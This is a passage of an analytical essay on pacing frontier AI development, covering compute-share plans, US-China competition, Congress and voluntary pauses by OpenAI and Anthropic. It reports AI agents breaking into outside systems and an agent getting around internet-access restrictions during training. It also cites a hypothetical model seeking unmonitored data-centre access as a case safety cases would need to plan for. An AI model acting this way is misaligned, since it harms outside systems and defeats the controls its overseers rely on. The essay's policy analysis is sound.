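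The stricter plan is hard to imagine in practice. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing under any rule, but companies pay for chips with revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue. Companies that sold nothing for two and a half years would not quadruple their chips in the first year unless a government paid. The plan also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of them stop working as models grow stronger, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes.

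The test is the most useful part of the exercise because it shows what a government would need to know before making such promises. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so a government that promised both a 1.6% limit and a 12-month deadline today would be guessing. It could instead fix the compute shares, which would settle the dates in Gan's model but leave the risk uncertain.

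### Could the United States act alone?

Competition from China is the main reason for a deadline. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It predicts that limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies held back finished models for longer, the true gap might not shrink, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for models to learn from. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

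*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. On this view, the US could give up some time and catch up later, as long as export controls on chips hold.

Domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle. The AI Futures Project claimed that the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to pace themselves. A commenter on its blog objected that no existing law mentions compute shares or capability caps, and that Congress would take too long to pass one.

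Congress has since become more favourable to regulation. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, and that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump strongly opposes pacing and binding rules. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 senators from outside the Democratic party.

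Wiblin sees more hope for narrower laws that both parties like. One would make companies protect their models' parameters from Chinese theft before training more powerful ones. It would in effect be a conditional pause, though supporters could describe it as a security measure.

### What companies have done voluntarily

Until a law exists, any restraint depends on the companies. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By that standard, Anthropic had no duty to pause in October, when its best public model was level with OpenAI's. The exemption applies when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests companies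 are most tempted to cut corners.

Both companies nevertheless stopped some work that summer after their agents broke into outside systems. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

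OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. This time it promised to pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By late November, it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*, so it had presumably resumed. In each of these pauses, the company, not a regulator, decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

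The episodes suggest that a company loses little ground by pausing for a few weeks. At the recent pace of 14 to 16 points a year on Epoch's index, a two-week pause loses about half a point. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and in October it was still level with Anthropic. But Anthropic was holding back some of its own work during the same summer, and neither company stopped everything. A full year's pause would lose about 15 points, five times the gap between the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the experience of 2026 is very weak evidence of whether a company could pause that long alone and stay competitive.

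It is even less informative about risk. No catastrophe followed the pauses, but one was unlikely in so short a time anyway. If the risk were 1% a month, the chance of getting through six months without a catastrophe would be 94%, or 97% if the pauses had halved the risk. Nobody could tell which was true by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened. Smaller incidents are more frequent and so more informative. OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after its largest run restarted, which suggests that the summer's repairs were incomplete, though the incident might have been worse without them. To find out what a pause achieves, outside evaluators would have to test the models before and after it, using tests that the developers had never seen.

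OpenAI has also called for safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Requiring one before training would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a check before release would miss. The company would have to make this argument about a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would need plans for surprises. The AI Futures Project's examples are a training run that produces a more capable model than expected and a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data centres.

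If companies approved their own safety cases, they would have about as much freedom as they had during the pauses of 2026. If outside assessors could reject a case, the requirement would work much like the AI Futures Project's risk limit, and the speed of frontier development would depend on how much risk the government accepted. No developer today could honestly promise to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, so that standard would stop frontier training. A limit of 1% a month might let some training continue, if the assessors could distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk.
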